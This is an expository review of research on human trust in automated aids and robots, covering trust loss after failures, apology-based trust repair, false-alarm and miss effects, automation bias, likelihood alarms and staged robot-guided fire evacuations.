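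Researchers call this pattern negativity bias, but much of it may not be bias. Trust in the experiment ended at about 71 on average. Someone who has seen a machine succeed 71 times in 100 should lower their estimate about 2.4 times as far after a failure as they raise it after a success, because a failure is less expected. In the two comparisons where only the aid's advice differed, failures moved trust 2.6 and 3.1 times as far as successes, not much more than the 2.4 expected without bias. Some bias probably remains, since Guo and Yang's model accounts for this effect and they still found that most people gave failures more weight.

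A machine's failures change what people do as well as how much they trust it. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had volunteers supervise a process with an aid that diagnosed faults, and varied how long the aid worked before it failed. A failure affected trust, complacency and automation bias more than correct advice did.

People also judge an error partly by its outcome. Among Yang and colleagues' volunteers who had first chosen the right picture, trust in the aid fell by 5.0 points after wrong advice if they ended up with the wrong answer, but by only 3.7 points after the same mistake if they ended up with the right one. A householder who happens to notice a smouldering cushion when the smoke alarm has stayed silent will probably lose too little trust in the alarm, even though the miss is as informative about its reliability as one that ends in a serious fire.

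Errors on easy tasks are especially damaging to trust. In experiments on target detection, volunteers whose aid failed on easy targets later distrusted it on hard ones, where they most needed help. Yang and colleagues found weaker evidence of the same effect. When people ended up with the wrong answer, wrong advice lowered their trust by 5.0 points if they had known the right answer beforehand and by 4.2 if they had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

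It makes sense to lose trust in a person who gets easy cases wrong, because that person will usually get hard ones wrong too. But the cases that are hard for a machine are often different from those that are hard for a person. A smoke alarm may go off because of steam, which a child could tell from smoke, yet detect a fire at 3am that every adult in the house would sleep through.

### Judging too early

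People also make up their minds on very little evidence. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes* (Furuya, Battistel and colleagues, 2024), 20 students watched a robot arm in virtual reality sort objects into two bins. The arm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Once a student felt they knew how accurate it was, its accuracy either changed or stayed the same, and they watched until they were confident which had happened.

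Participants typically watched only five to seven more objects. When accuracy changed by 50 percentage points, they correctly identified the direction 67% of the time. They were right 48% of the time for changes of 25 points and 36% of the time when nothing had changed. Random guessing among "up", "down" and "no change" would be right a third of the time.

Furuya and colleagues argue that the students did worse than they would have by simply counting successes. When accuracy rose from 50% to 75%, a student who reported a rise whenever they saw at least four successes in six would have been right 83% of the time, while the students were right 50% of the time. This comparison overstates the advantage of counting, because the same rule would also report a rise 34% of the time when accuracy had stayed at 50%. Six objects are too few to judge by. The students' main mistake was to stop watching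 so early, and those who watched for longer did better.

First impressions of a real machine can be wrong in the same way. A machine that is right three times in four has nearly a one in five chance of getting all of its first six tasks right.

### Different kinds of failure

Guo and Yang's model treats every failure alike, but whether a machine repeats one failure or fails in different ways can also affect trust. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people assemble puzzles with a robot arm that failed three times. The arm could freeze for 15 seconds, put a triangle in the wrong place, or close its gripper too loosely and carry on as if holding the piece. Some people saw the same failure three times, and others saw three different ones. Repeated failures of one kind damaged trust and the robot's perceived intelligence less than a mixture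 did.

It is reasonable to lose more trust after three unrelated faults than after one recurring fault. A person can learn to watch for a loose gripper, but unrelated faults suggest more to come. Muir and Moray had similarly found that a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large constant one. In a warning system, a miss that always happens in the same circumstances is easier to tolerate, if someone has noticed the pattern.

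People seem to lose trust in a machine that makes errors, even if its manner is friendly. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people talked and made decisions with Pepper, a humanoid robot. Sometimes Pepper gave sound advice, and sometimes it interrupted people or pressed illogical suggestions on them. Its errors reduced both people's trust in it and its influence on their decisions, whether it gestured and made eye contact or stayed still. When the expressive robot made errors, people's levels of oxytocin, a hormone associated with bonding, rose, and those with the highest levels trusted it least.

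### Winning trust back

A machine can also be programmed to respond to its own failures. Robinette, Howard and Wagner tested this in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, with 319 people in an online simulation of an office. A robot led each person to a meeting room, either directly or with a pointless detour through another room. Then a fire alarm sounded, and the person had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to a different exit about as far away.

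After a direct trip, 71% followed the robot, compared with only 24% after a detour. Some of those who had taken the detour also saw a message in a speech bubble above the robot. An apology or a promise to do better made no significant difference when it appeared on arrival at the meeting room. When either appeared during the emergency, about the same share of people followed the robot as had followed the one that made no mistake. The message "This exit is closer" had the same effect during the emergency, but an empty speech bubble did not, so drawing attention to the robot does not alone explain the result.

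Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise about "this time" is concrete, while one about "next time" is too vague because there may never be a next time. The evidence on timing is weaker than the evidence that late messages work. Each message group had between 25 and 41 people, and the difference between the two promises was statistically significant, but the difference between an early and a late apology was not. The researchers also excluded people who could not identify the message afterwards, although many people would miss it in a real fire.

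Other robots have recovered only part of the trust they lost. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues had 30 people do construction tasks with a four-legged robot. After a failure, the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. This won back 44% of the lost trust when it was delivering materials and 38% when it was gathering information. Most of the recovery was in ratings of how the robot interacted and communicated. Ratings of its competence, which matters most in a warning device, recovered only partly.

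### Should a machine win trust back without improving?

None of the messages in the office simulation made the robot any better at finding exits. People believed "This exit is closer" without checking, although the marked exit was about as near.

The messages may have brought people's trust closer to the right level. One detour on the way to a meeting is weak evidence about whether a robot can lead people to an exit, so many of those who abandoned it may have overreacted. But any such improvement would have been luck, because the same messages would presumably have worked just as well for a robot pointing to a locked door. If a faulty machine would display the same promise as a repaired one, the promise has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind about whether the machine works.

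An apology carries information if the machine can produce it only by detecting its own mistake. In an experiment by Tabatabaei and colleagues, volunteers gave higher ratings to robots that acknowledged a failure than to robots that carried on regardless, particularly when the robot had misplaced or failed to grip a piece. The volunteers had some reason for this, because a machine that reports its own faults is easier to supervise and comes close to Bainbridge's ideal of equipment that fails obviously. However, the researchers scripted both the failures and the acknowledgements, and a manufacturer could script an apology just as easily.

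Tabatabaei and colleagues cite work by Nesset and colleagues, who found that when a robot failed a second time, trust fell further if it had promised to improve after the first failure than if it had made no response. A manufacturer that wants a lasting benefit from an apology therefore also has to fix the fault.

### Lowering trust on purpose

When people trust a machine too much, a responsible designer should want to reduce their trust. Naderi and colleagues call this "trust dampening". Designers can do it by, for example, explaining the machine's limitations or showing a confidence level for each answer. Experiments on dampening are harder to find than experiments on repair, perhaps because few companies want customers to think less of a product. Yang and colleagues told all their volunteers that the aid was imperfect, so their results do not show whether telling them had any effect.

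A single caution at the start may not be enough, because in Guo and Yang's model its effect nearly disappears after many successes. Suppose the caution lowers a person's starting values from 8 and 2 to 5 and 5, which cuts trust from 0.80 to 0.50. After a hundred successes of weight 1, trust is 0.95 with the caution and 0.98 without it. By then the user may also have stopped checking the machine.

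A reminder at the moment of decision might work better, if the timing that helped Robinette and colleagues' robot also works for lowering trust. It may not, and people may learn to ignore a caution that appears every time. A more ambitious idea is to have the machine adjust its behaviour to each user. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) describes a robot that would decide when to respect its teammate's trust based on an estimate of that trust, its surroundings and its own actions. To correct someone's trust in the right direction, the robot would also need an accurate estimate of its own ability, because an estimate that was too high would lead it to encourage overtrust.

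The crudest method is to make the machine fail more often. The experiments on failure support Bainbridge's objection to it. A less harmful method is to stage a hazard in a drill and show users what the machine detects and misses.

### What a clean record can show

A person can adjust their trust in a machine sensibly after every event and still be badly wrong if the events are of the wrong kind. For example, people can't learn how often a machine misses hazards unless they see how it performs when hazards are present.

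If a machine has detected all of the n hazards it has faced, its miss rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It follows from the chance that a machine that misses a fraction m of hazards will detect all n of them. If its misses are independent, that chance is (1 − m)ⁿ, which equals 5% when m is roughly 3 ÷ n.

| Hazards faced, all detected | Miss rate could still be as high as |
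|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single miss in 300 hazards would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. The rule also assumes that future hazards resemble past ones. An alarm that detects 300 flaming pans in a row may have a very low miss rate for flaming pans but a higher one for smouldering sofas.

A thousand days with no fire and no alarm don't show whether the alarm can detect a fire, because one with a dead sensor would also have stayed silent. They do suggest that its false alarm rate is low, probably below 0.3% a day.

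In some homes, a long silence from the smoke alarm should be worrying. Suppose cooking sets off a working alarm in a certain kitchen about once every hundred days. The chance that it would stay silent for 1,000 days is less than 1 in 20,000, while a dead alarm certainly would. A resident whose cooking has never set off the alarm has good reason to press the test button.

People probably do not keep these two records apart. Someone who starts with α at 8 and β at 2, and counts each quiet day as a success, will reach a trust of 0.998 after 1,000 quiet days. If they counted fires separately, their trust that the machine would detect one would still be 0.80, their initial guess. In Guo and Yang's model, people find out straight away whether the machine succeeded. With warning devices they often don't, so the same way of learning that works well in the laboratory can make people nearly certain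 that a device works without any evidence.

No household can collect the evidence that the rule of three requires. If a home had a fire every fifty years, its residents would need 15,000 years to see 300 fires. A manufacturer or fire service could collect records of that many in one year from 15,000 such homes. Pooled records are therefore far more informative than personal experience, but they describe the average alarm, so a tenant can't learn from them whether the alarm in the hall is behind a closed door.

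### From everyday tasks to emergencies

Many machines that give safety information also do ordinary jobs, and people see them do those jobs every day. After thousands of successes, people naturally expect a machine to cope with an emergency too. People in the office simulation readily made this kind of judgment, and the route a robot took to a meeting strongly affected whether they would follow it in a fire.

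An overall success rate can hide complete failure in emergencies. Two machines might each get 99% of everyday tasks right, while one handles every emergency correctly and the other handles none. If one task in a thousand is an emergency, their overall success rates are 99.0% and 98.9%. Over 10,000 tasks, chance alone typically moves the rate by about that difference, so a user who kept an accurate count of successes and failures for years might be unable to tell which machine they had.

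There are also reasons to expect a machine to perform worse in an emergency than in everyday use. Designers hear about common errors and correct them, but they may never learn about rare ones. A fire can cut off the power or network the machine needs, or block its camera with smoke. An emergency may also require a part of the machine that ordinary tasks never use. For example, a robot may know the corridors of a building without being able to tell where a fire is.

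Everyday success still shows that the power is on and that any parts the two kinds of task share are working. How much more it shows depends on how much the tasks share, which a user usually can't tell from the outside.

Lee and Moray listed process (how the machine works) and purpose (what its designers built it to do) as possible bases for trust, alongside performance. These matter most where a track record is least informative. A householder could watch a smoke alarm respond to burnt toast for years without learning that it does not detect carbon monoxide, a gas that needs its own detector. They could work this out if they knew that the alarm detects particles in the air.

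## Laboratory experiments with alarms and automated monitors

Researchers watch how people respond to a machine's alarms because asking people how much they trust the machine doesn't show what they will do when an alarm sounds. They usually give volunteers two jobs at once. One job, such as keeping a moving dot on target with a joystick or flying a simulated aircraft, occupies their hands and eyes. The other is to notice when a gauge goes out of range, and a machine helps by sounding an alarm. The researchers decide in advance how often the machine will be wrong, and whether it will sound false alarms or miss real problems.

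Compliance is easy to measure in this set-up, because experimenters can record whether and how quickly a volunteer responds to the alarm. Reliance is harder to measure, because it consists of not checking the gauge while the alarm is silent. But volunteers who keep glancing at the gauge have less attention for the joystick and steer worse, so steering during the quiet periods is a rough measure of reliance.

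### False alarms against misses

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) describes an experiment with 32 students. Each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of which contained a fault. Reading the gauge took some mental arithmetic. A quarter of the students had no aid, and a quarter had a perfect one. The rest had an aid that was right on 60% of trials, and they knew which kind of error to expect from it.

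| Aid | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | Steering error before any alarm | Response time to faults with a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 131 | 0.91 s (no alarm) |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 98 | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 243 | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 182 | 0.37 s |

(Dixon and colleagues' text gives the steering figures for no aid and the perfect aid the other way round, but their conclusions make sense only in this order.)

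The aid's misses affected only reliance. Students whose aid missed most faults steered worse than those with a perfect aid because they had to watch the gauge themselves. They caught about 95% of the faults the aid missed, and when the alarm sounded, they responded as quickly as the other students.

Students whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as students with a perfect aid, presumably because they checked the gauge first. They also steered badly while the aid was silent, even though it never missed a fault and so they could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. They did worse on both jobs than students with no aid.

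Despite checking, they also wrongly agreed with 35% of the false alarms. The alarm therefore produced both a cry-wolf effect and automation bias in the same people, who were slow to accept true warnings but still accepted false ones.

The groups had only eight students each, with one later excluded, and the difference in steering between the two imperfect aids could be due to chance. The comparison with the perfect aid is much firmer, but its meaning is less clear. The false-alarm aid sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. A student who fully trusted its silence might still have read the gauge early, knowing that an alarm would probably come soon and need checking. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation and noted that these students responded more slowly, not faster. That shows reading early didn't help, but students may still have tried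 it.

### Where pilots looked

*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) reports an earlier experiment from the same laboratory that measured attention more directly. A camera tracked the eyes of 39 student pilots as they flew a simulated drone, searched the ground for targets and watched for system failures. During quiet periods, pilots with no aid spent 13% of their time looking at the system gauges. A perfect aid cut this to about 6%. An aid that tended to miss failures raised it to 19%, and one prone to false alarms lowered it only to 11%.

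Because alarms were rare in this experiment, it is less likely that the pilots were only preparing for the next one. But the aid prone to false alarms also missed one failure in ten, so some watching was justified.

The pilots' eye movements also showed how the cry-wolf effect works. When an alarm sounded at a busy moment, pilots with the perfect aid or the miss-prone one looked at the gauges after about 4 seconds. Those with the false-alarm-prone aid took 16 seconds, and then spent about 7 seconds longer than pilots with the perfect aid making sure the failure was real. At busy times, pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid detected 42% of failures, compared with 58% for pilots with the miss-prone aid and 92% for pilots with no aid. When the pilots weren't busy, every group detected every failure. These percentages are based on at most ten failures per pilot, but unreliable alarms seem to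 do the most damage when people have little time to check them.

### Why the two responses are not fully separate

Meyer had argued that compliance with alarms should depend only on how often the alarms are right, and reliance on silence only on how often silence is right. He and two colleagues tested this on 60 students, using a task that avoids some of the problems in the Illinois experiments. The students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before each image, a red cue suggested that the digit was there or a green cue suggested that it wasn't. Both cues were sometimes wrong, and the students learned after every image whether they had been right.

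For some students, the green cue was right either 75% or 95% of the time, while the red cue stayed at 90%. Green's accuracy made no detectable difference to how far these students followed red. For others, red's accuracy was either 75% or 95%, while green's stayed at 90%. These students followed green when red was right 95% of the time, but showed no measurable tendency to follow it when red was right only 75% of the time, although green was equally accurate in both cases.

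A general impression of the machine's quality can't explain this by itself, because the two poorer sets of cues were equally good at distinguishing targets from non-targets, yet only the set with many false alarms affected the other response. The usual explanation, that people notice false alarms more than misses, doesn't fit well either, because the green cue was as visible as the red one and the students found out about both kinds of error at once.

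Meyer's team suggested instead that people are more afraid of overlooking something than of acting unnecessarily, so any doubt about a machine first makes them less willing to do nothing. An experiment by Gérard and Manzey is consistent with this. Compliance fell by about a quarter when the share of correct alarms dropped from 90% to 70%, but reliance fell by as much when the share of correct silences dropped only from 98% to 93%. The students in Meyer's experiment lost no more points for a miss than for a false alarm, so they must have been this cautious already. Such caution would often be sensible outside the laboratory, where a miss can be fatal.

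Misses may also affect compliance as well as reliance. Rice found that they slightly weakened compliance when people searched for weapons in aerial photographs. So false alarms fairly consistently reduce both responses, while misses mainly reduce reliance and sometimes slightly reduce compliance.

Meyer's students also trusted the cues too little. With the better cues, they would have been right about 92% of the time if they had copied the machine and ignored the image, but they scored roughly 85% to 88%.

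### Complacency and constant reliability

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people fly a simulator for four half-hour sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people, either high or low, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose system was constant were substantially worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions it missed.

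People checked the system less because its behavior stayed constant, not only because it had a good record. Even a system that isn't very good gives people no reason to keep checking if it behaves the same way for long enough. Designers could counter this by varying how the work is divided between the person and the machine.

When people's only job was to watch for malfunctions, they did it very well regardless of the system's reliability. People with three jobs evidently shifted attention away from the one a machine was already doing. Whether they shifted too much depends on how much harm a missed malfunction does compared with bad steering, which a simulator experiment doesn't establish.

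### What an aid adds and takes away

To call an error automation bias, researchers have to show that people would have noticed the problem without the machine. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that compared people with and without an automated aid. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights, steering while they responded to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events, and for six others it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

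Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), an Aviation Today report on the work by Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, treated the gap as a reason to worry about modern cockpit design.

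Yet the students with the aid did better overall. The table breaks down the correct responses. The figure for students without the aid on the six wrong-instruction events is derived from the other figures by subtraction.

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 where the aid was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 where the aid was wrong | 2.1 | 6.0 |
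| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid gained about 11 correct responses and lost about 6, so it would do net harm if the events it got wrong mattered, on average, more than about 1.8 times as much as the ones it got right. Designers test machines most thoroughly on common events, so the events a machine gets wrong will often be unusual, and in aviation or medicine unusual events can easily be twice as dangerous as routine ones.

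The students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so a belief that it was nearly perfect does not explain why they followed it. A researcher who asked them only how reliable they thought it was would have concluded that they trusted it too little. Yet they depended on it too much, at least on the events where it failed. Those who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

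### Does a second person help?

Skitka's next experiment tested whether adding a second person would reduce errors. Forty-eight students flew alone and 48 pairs flew as pilot and co-pilot. Both members of a pair had to watch the gauges, though the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to do. On average, crews missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference to either kind of error.

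If each person had independently missed 31% of the unannounced events, a pair would have missed about 10%. A drop that large would have been easy to notice, so either the two students tended to miss the same events, or each watched less because the other was there.

Skitka also tried three kinds of warning about the aid itself. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect. Telling students that they must check each instruction, rather than that they could, made no reliable difference. Explaining automation bias and how to avoid it cut the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but didn't help them catch events the aid failed to announce. A plausible reason is that an instruction gives people an occasion to remember the training, which they don't get when the aid is silent.

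### Looking without seeing

People can also keep checking but do it less well. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students search 320 pictures of circuit boards for defects. Each picture was blurred except for a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of the board the student looked at and for how long. Half the students worked alone. The others saw defects marked in red, and believed that a robot arm had inspected the boards first and made the marks. The marks covered every defect in the first three quarters of the experiment, but missed five in the last quarter.

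Students working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and students working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups searched about the same area for about the same time, and both said they had worked hard and felt responsible. A manager who tracked inspectors' hours, or even their mouse movements, would not have noticed the difference. Cymek and colleagues think the students working after the robot kept looking but paid less attention to what they saw.

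The evidence for this is weak. The difference is statistically significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test, which checks for a drop but not a rise, and nobody measured attention itself. The robot was a prop that did not inspect anything, though the students didn't express any doubts about it.

Even if the effect is real, it is small compared with the benefit. Students working alone found about 80% of the defects. The robot marked 95%, and if the students left its marks in place, the two together found about 98%. They would have found about 99% if the students had stayed as attentive as when they worked alone. The second inspection was still worth having, but about twice as many defects got through as one would expect from multiplying the two error rates.

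### Unreliable warnings for drivers

The cry-wolf effect matters for cars because a system that warns early enough to be useful will often warn about collisions that were never close to happening. Two driving experiments published in March 2026 tested the effect, and the results of both differ somewhat from what its simple version predicts.

Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, showed drivers short dashcam clips and asked them to respond as soon as they saw a hazard. In the first experiment, every clip contained a hazard. In one block, a series of beeps came between half a second before the hazard appeared and a tenth of a second after, except in one clip in five, which had no beeps. The beeps helped even when they came after the hazard appeared. The earliest ones made drivers about 0.4 seconds faster, with only a small loss of accuracy. As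 with Dixon and colleagues' miss-prone aid, missing warnings did not stop people from using the others.

In the second experiment, half the clips had no hazard, and some of those had beeps. The warnings now did not help drivers detect hazards at all. This apparent cry-wolf effect was equally strong in two groups. For one group, the beeps were unrelated to the hazards, so ignoring them was right. For the other, 80% of the beeps were true, but drivers ignored them too. If people adjusted their response to the predictive value of the warnings, as most research on the cry-wolf effect suggests, the second group should have got some benefit.

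There are several possible reasons why it didn't. Drivers correctly found hazards more than nine times in ten without help, so the warnings could add little. The second experiment also introduced harmless clips and false alarms at the same time. In the first experiment, drivers already knew there would be a hazard, and the beep signalled when to respond. The drivers still heard the beeps, since they were quicker to report that a clip was harmless if it contained one.

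Song and Wolfe also suggest that the number of false alarms matters. Their drivers had at least 20 in a session, whereas in several simulator experiments with eight or fewer, drivers complied about as often whatever the false-alarm rate. One of those experiments found a benefit to false alarms, because drivers who had learned to ignore an oversensitive system were less affected when it missed a real hazard. People may tolerate a certain number of false alarms before they give up on a system, but nobody has established the number, or whether it would be the same over a year of driving as over an hour in a laboratory.

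In *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026) had eighty drivers spend about half an hour on a simulated motorway. Each driver received three alerts that an emergency vehicle was coming up behind them, one of which was false. The false alert came first for half the drivers and second for the others.

Drivers whose first alert was true delayed the ambulance by 1.6 seconds on average, compared with 8.5 seconds for drivers who received a false alert first and then a true one. A single false alarm had a large effect when it was the only evidence drivers had. But by the third alert, every driver had received one true alert and one false one, and the delays were 3.6 and 4.0 seconds, a difference that could easily be chance.

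Weibull and colleagues conclude that drivers cope well with a false alarm if they have had a true one before. The result also fits a simpler explanation, Guo and Yang's model of trust as a weighted count. In that model the order of successes and failures makes no difference, so two drivers with the same record should end up with the same trust. A bad start would then do no permanent harm, as long as people get enough true alarms afterwards and haven't switched the system off.

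The reason for a false alarm seems to matter too. Song and Wolfe cite experiments in which drivers were more forgiving of a false alarm if they could see why the system had given it, for example because a pedestrian stopped at the kerb. Such a warning is still unnecessary, but it shows that the sensor works, so drivers are probably right to be more forgiving of it.

### Telling people how often the alarm is wrong

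If people misjudge an alarm, the cheapest remedy is to tell them its error rate. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tried this with 70 volunteers who searched sonar images for naval mines. A detector helped them at two settings, and at both it was right on 83% of images. Half the images contained a mine, which gives these predictive values:

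| Setting | Mines flagged | Harmless images flagged | Alarms that were right | Silences that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low false-alarm rate | 78% | 12% | 87% | 80% |
| High false-alarm rate | 90% | 24% | 79% | 88% |

Volunteers who knew the detector's false-alarm rate trusted it more and made more consistent decisions than those who didn't. When the detector flagged more images, uninformed volunteers became more willing to report mines themselves, although mines were no more common than before. Informed volunteers' willingness to report mines hardly changed.

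Disclosure raised people's trust in the detector, but the detector did not make either group better at finding mines. After some practice, volunteers got 84% of images right without it and 81% or 82% with it.

The stated false-alarm rate may have been part of the problem. The instructions gave it as 24% of trials at the high setting, but the true figure was 24% of the images without a mine, or 12% of all images. To decide how to respond to an alarm, an operator needs to know the share of alarms that are right, which Knocton and colleagues suggest disclosing next. With mines in half the images, mistaking 24% for the share of alarms that are false would do little harm, because the actual share at that setting was 21%. If only one image in a hundred contained a mine, about 96% of alarms would be false, and the same mistake would leave an operator badly misinformed.

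### Letting people see the mistakes

People might learn more from watching a machine fail than from being told its accuracy as a percentage. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) had 80 students sort products into good and faulty ones, with an aid that was right either 90% or 70% of the time. All the students first did 80 practice trials, learning after each decision whether they had been right. Half then kept getting this feedback and half did not.

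Working alone, the students were right about 82% of the time. The percentages here are converted from d′, assuming that people made both kinds of error equally often.

| | Aid alone | Student and aid, no further feedback | Student and aid, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better aid | 90% | 84% | 89% |
| Poorer aid | 70% | 79% | 79% |

Continued feedback improved students' performance with the better aid by about five percentage points, almost to the level they would have reached by copying the aid. Feedback did not help students who had the poorer aid. They would have done best to ignore the aid, but they kept following it some of the time even though they could see it fail on nearly a third of trials.

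So practice with visible failures wasn't enough to teach people how to use either aid well. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat the job as teamwork and feel they should contribute something even when the machine is better, and take some of its advice even when it is worse. If that's right, telling people more about the machine won't help much unless somebody also tells them which decisions are theirs.

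Feedback can also be hard to provide, because somebody has to know the right answer. A factory could test a sample of products properly, but a driver who brakes for a warning may never learn whether there would have been a crash.

### Alarms that state their likelihood

An alarm that only sounds or stays silent throws away most of what its sensor has measured. A likelihood alarm keeps some of it by giving different signals for probable and merely possible hazards. The mining alarms from Zuniga and colleagues' experiment show what this could add. Suppose a designer put their strictest and loosest thresholds into one device, with a red signal for readings above the strict one and amber for readings between the two. Over 10,000 occasions with 100 hazards, it would perform like this:

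| Signal | Hazards | False alarms | Probability of a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 67 | 297 | 18% |
| Amber | 24 | 1,188 | 2% |
| Either, with no distinction | 91 | 1,485 | 6% |

Someone for whom acting is worthwhile only when the chance of a hazard is above 10% should ignore the undivided alarm, and would miss all 91 hazards. With the likelihood alarm, they should act on red and would catch 67 of them, even though the sensor is no better than before.

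The experimental results are encouraging but limited. Wiczorek and Meyer cite a study in which people followed the alerts that were likely to be right and did the task by hand when an alert was doubtful. In a driving simulator study that Song and Wolfe describe, drivers responded inappropriately to unnecessary warnings less often with graded alerts than with a single-stage alert, and they trusted the graded alerts more. Those drivers were distracted and the hazard was always a braking car ahead, so the result may not carry over to vaguer dangers.

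People who learn that amber signals are nearly always false will probably stop checking them, and in the example they would then miss about a quarter of the hazards that the sensor had detected. That is still an improvement for someone who would otherwise have ignored every alarm, but it's a loss for someone who would have answered them all, and a designer can't easily know which kind of user will buy the device.

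### Rare faults and real danger

In most of these experiments, faults occurred every minute or so, and often on half of all trials. Faults are much rarer in ordinary use, so a larger share of alarms are false and the cry-wolf effect could be much stronger. But the false alarms may also be weeks apart, and people may forgive or forget them. Twenty false alarms in a year could affect people quite differently from twenty in an hour, and an experiment that lasts an afternoon can't measure the difference.

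Rare faults are also harder to notice. Song and Wolfe note that people searching medical scans or luggage miss more targets when targets are uncommon. Volunteers who expect a fault at any moment are probably more alert than a night-shift operator who hasn't seen one in months, so the complacency experiments may understate the problem.

Nobody in these studies was in danger. Volunteers worked for points, small payments or course credit, and were often told how much each task mattered. Dixon and colleagues told their students to treat steering and fault-finding as equally important, but a pilot with an engine fire would not. Fear might make people more or less likely to check an alarm before obeying it. Wiczorek and Meyer cite an experiment in which people did more of the work by hand as the risk rose, but that risk was also part of the experiment.

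Most of the volunteers could also check the machine against a gauge, a map or a picture in front of them. Skitka's students even knew that their gauges were always right. Their errors came from not looking at this second source, which someone in a smoke-filled corridor may not have.

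## Staged emergencies in which a robot gives directions

People in burning buildings often ignore the alarm, and many who do leave head for the entrance they know, even if an emergency exit is closer. Engineers at Georgia Tech hoped that robots stationed in high-rise buildings could urge people to leave and point them to an exit. Such a robot can do more good or more harm than an alarm because it gives directions as well as a warning. The engineers staged a fire to find out whether people would follow such a robot, and whether they would stop following one that had made mistakes.

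### The robot in the smoky hallway

The Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment with 42 volunteers, most of them college students, who did not know its purpose. They first followed a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, and for some volunteers drove it into the wrong room and twice round in a circle before it reached the conference room.

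Once the conference room door was closed, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. Volunteers who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs. Its white arms pointed to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had entered through was in another direction and was marked with exit signs.

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) reports that all 26 people in its main study followed the robot, including 13 who had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. Thirteen is a small group, and all of them could plausibly have followed the robot even if as many as one in five people would refuse. But that result would be very unlikely if half of people would refuse, which is roughly what the same researchers had found in tests on a computer screen.

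The other 16 volunteers took part in small follow-up studies. For several of them, the robot stopped moving during the first errand and an experimenter said it had broken down. Some still followed it in the emergency. For other volunteers, the robot made obvious errors during the emergency itself, pointing them to a dark room blocked by furniture. Some headed for that room, and most did not leave the way they had come in.

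In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Paul Robinette, who ran the experiment for his doctorate, said that 37 of the 42 volunteers in all followed the robot, two waited beside it for more instructions, and three used the marked exit. Everyone in the main study followed the robot, so the five who didn't must have been among the 16 people in the follow-ups. Robinette's statement in GTRI's press release that "all of the volunteers" followed the robot is true only of the main study.

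It is debatable how much of this was overtrust. In the main study, the robot pointed to a real exit and the smoke was in the hallway people had come in through, so trying another way out was not obviously a mistake. A wrong turn on the way to a conference room is also fairly weak evidence about whether a robot knows where the exits are. The dark room is much better evidence of overtrust, because people could see that there was no way out through it and already knew another exit. However, only a handful of people faced that situation, and it was the one in which people started to doubt the robot.

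### Virtual mazes with money or survival at stake

The same laboratory had got very different results online. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people recruited through a crowdsourcing site steered through office-like mazes in a web browser. Before each of two rounds, they chose whether to have a robot guide them. The robot either went straight to the exit in about 30 seconds, wandered for about 90 seconds before finding it, or stopped in a corner far from the exit. It performed the same way in both rounds, though participants weren't told it would.

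In one experiment, 106 people could earn a $1 bonus by getting out within 30 seconds. After that, the bonus shrank, reaching nothing by 90 seconds. In the other, the researchers asked 129 people to act as they would in a real emergency and told them they would survive only if they found the exit in time. A 60-second countdown ran in the middle of the screen.

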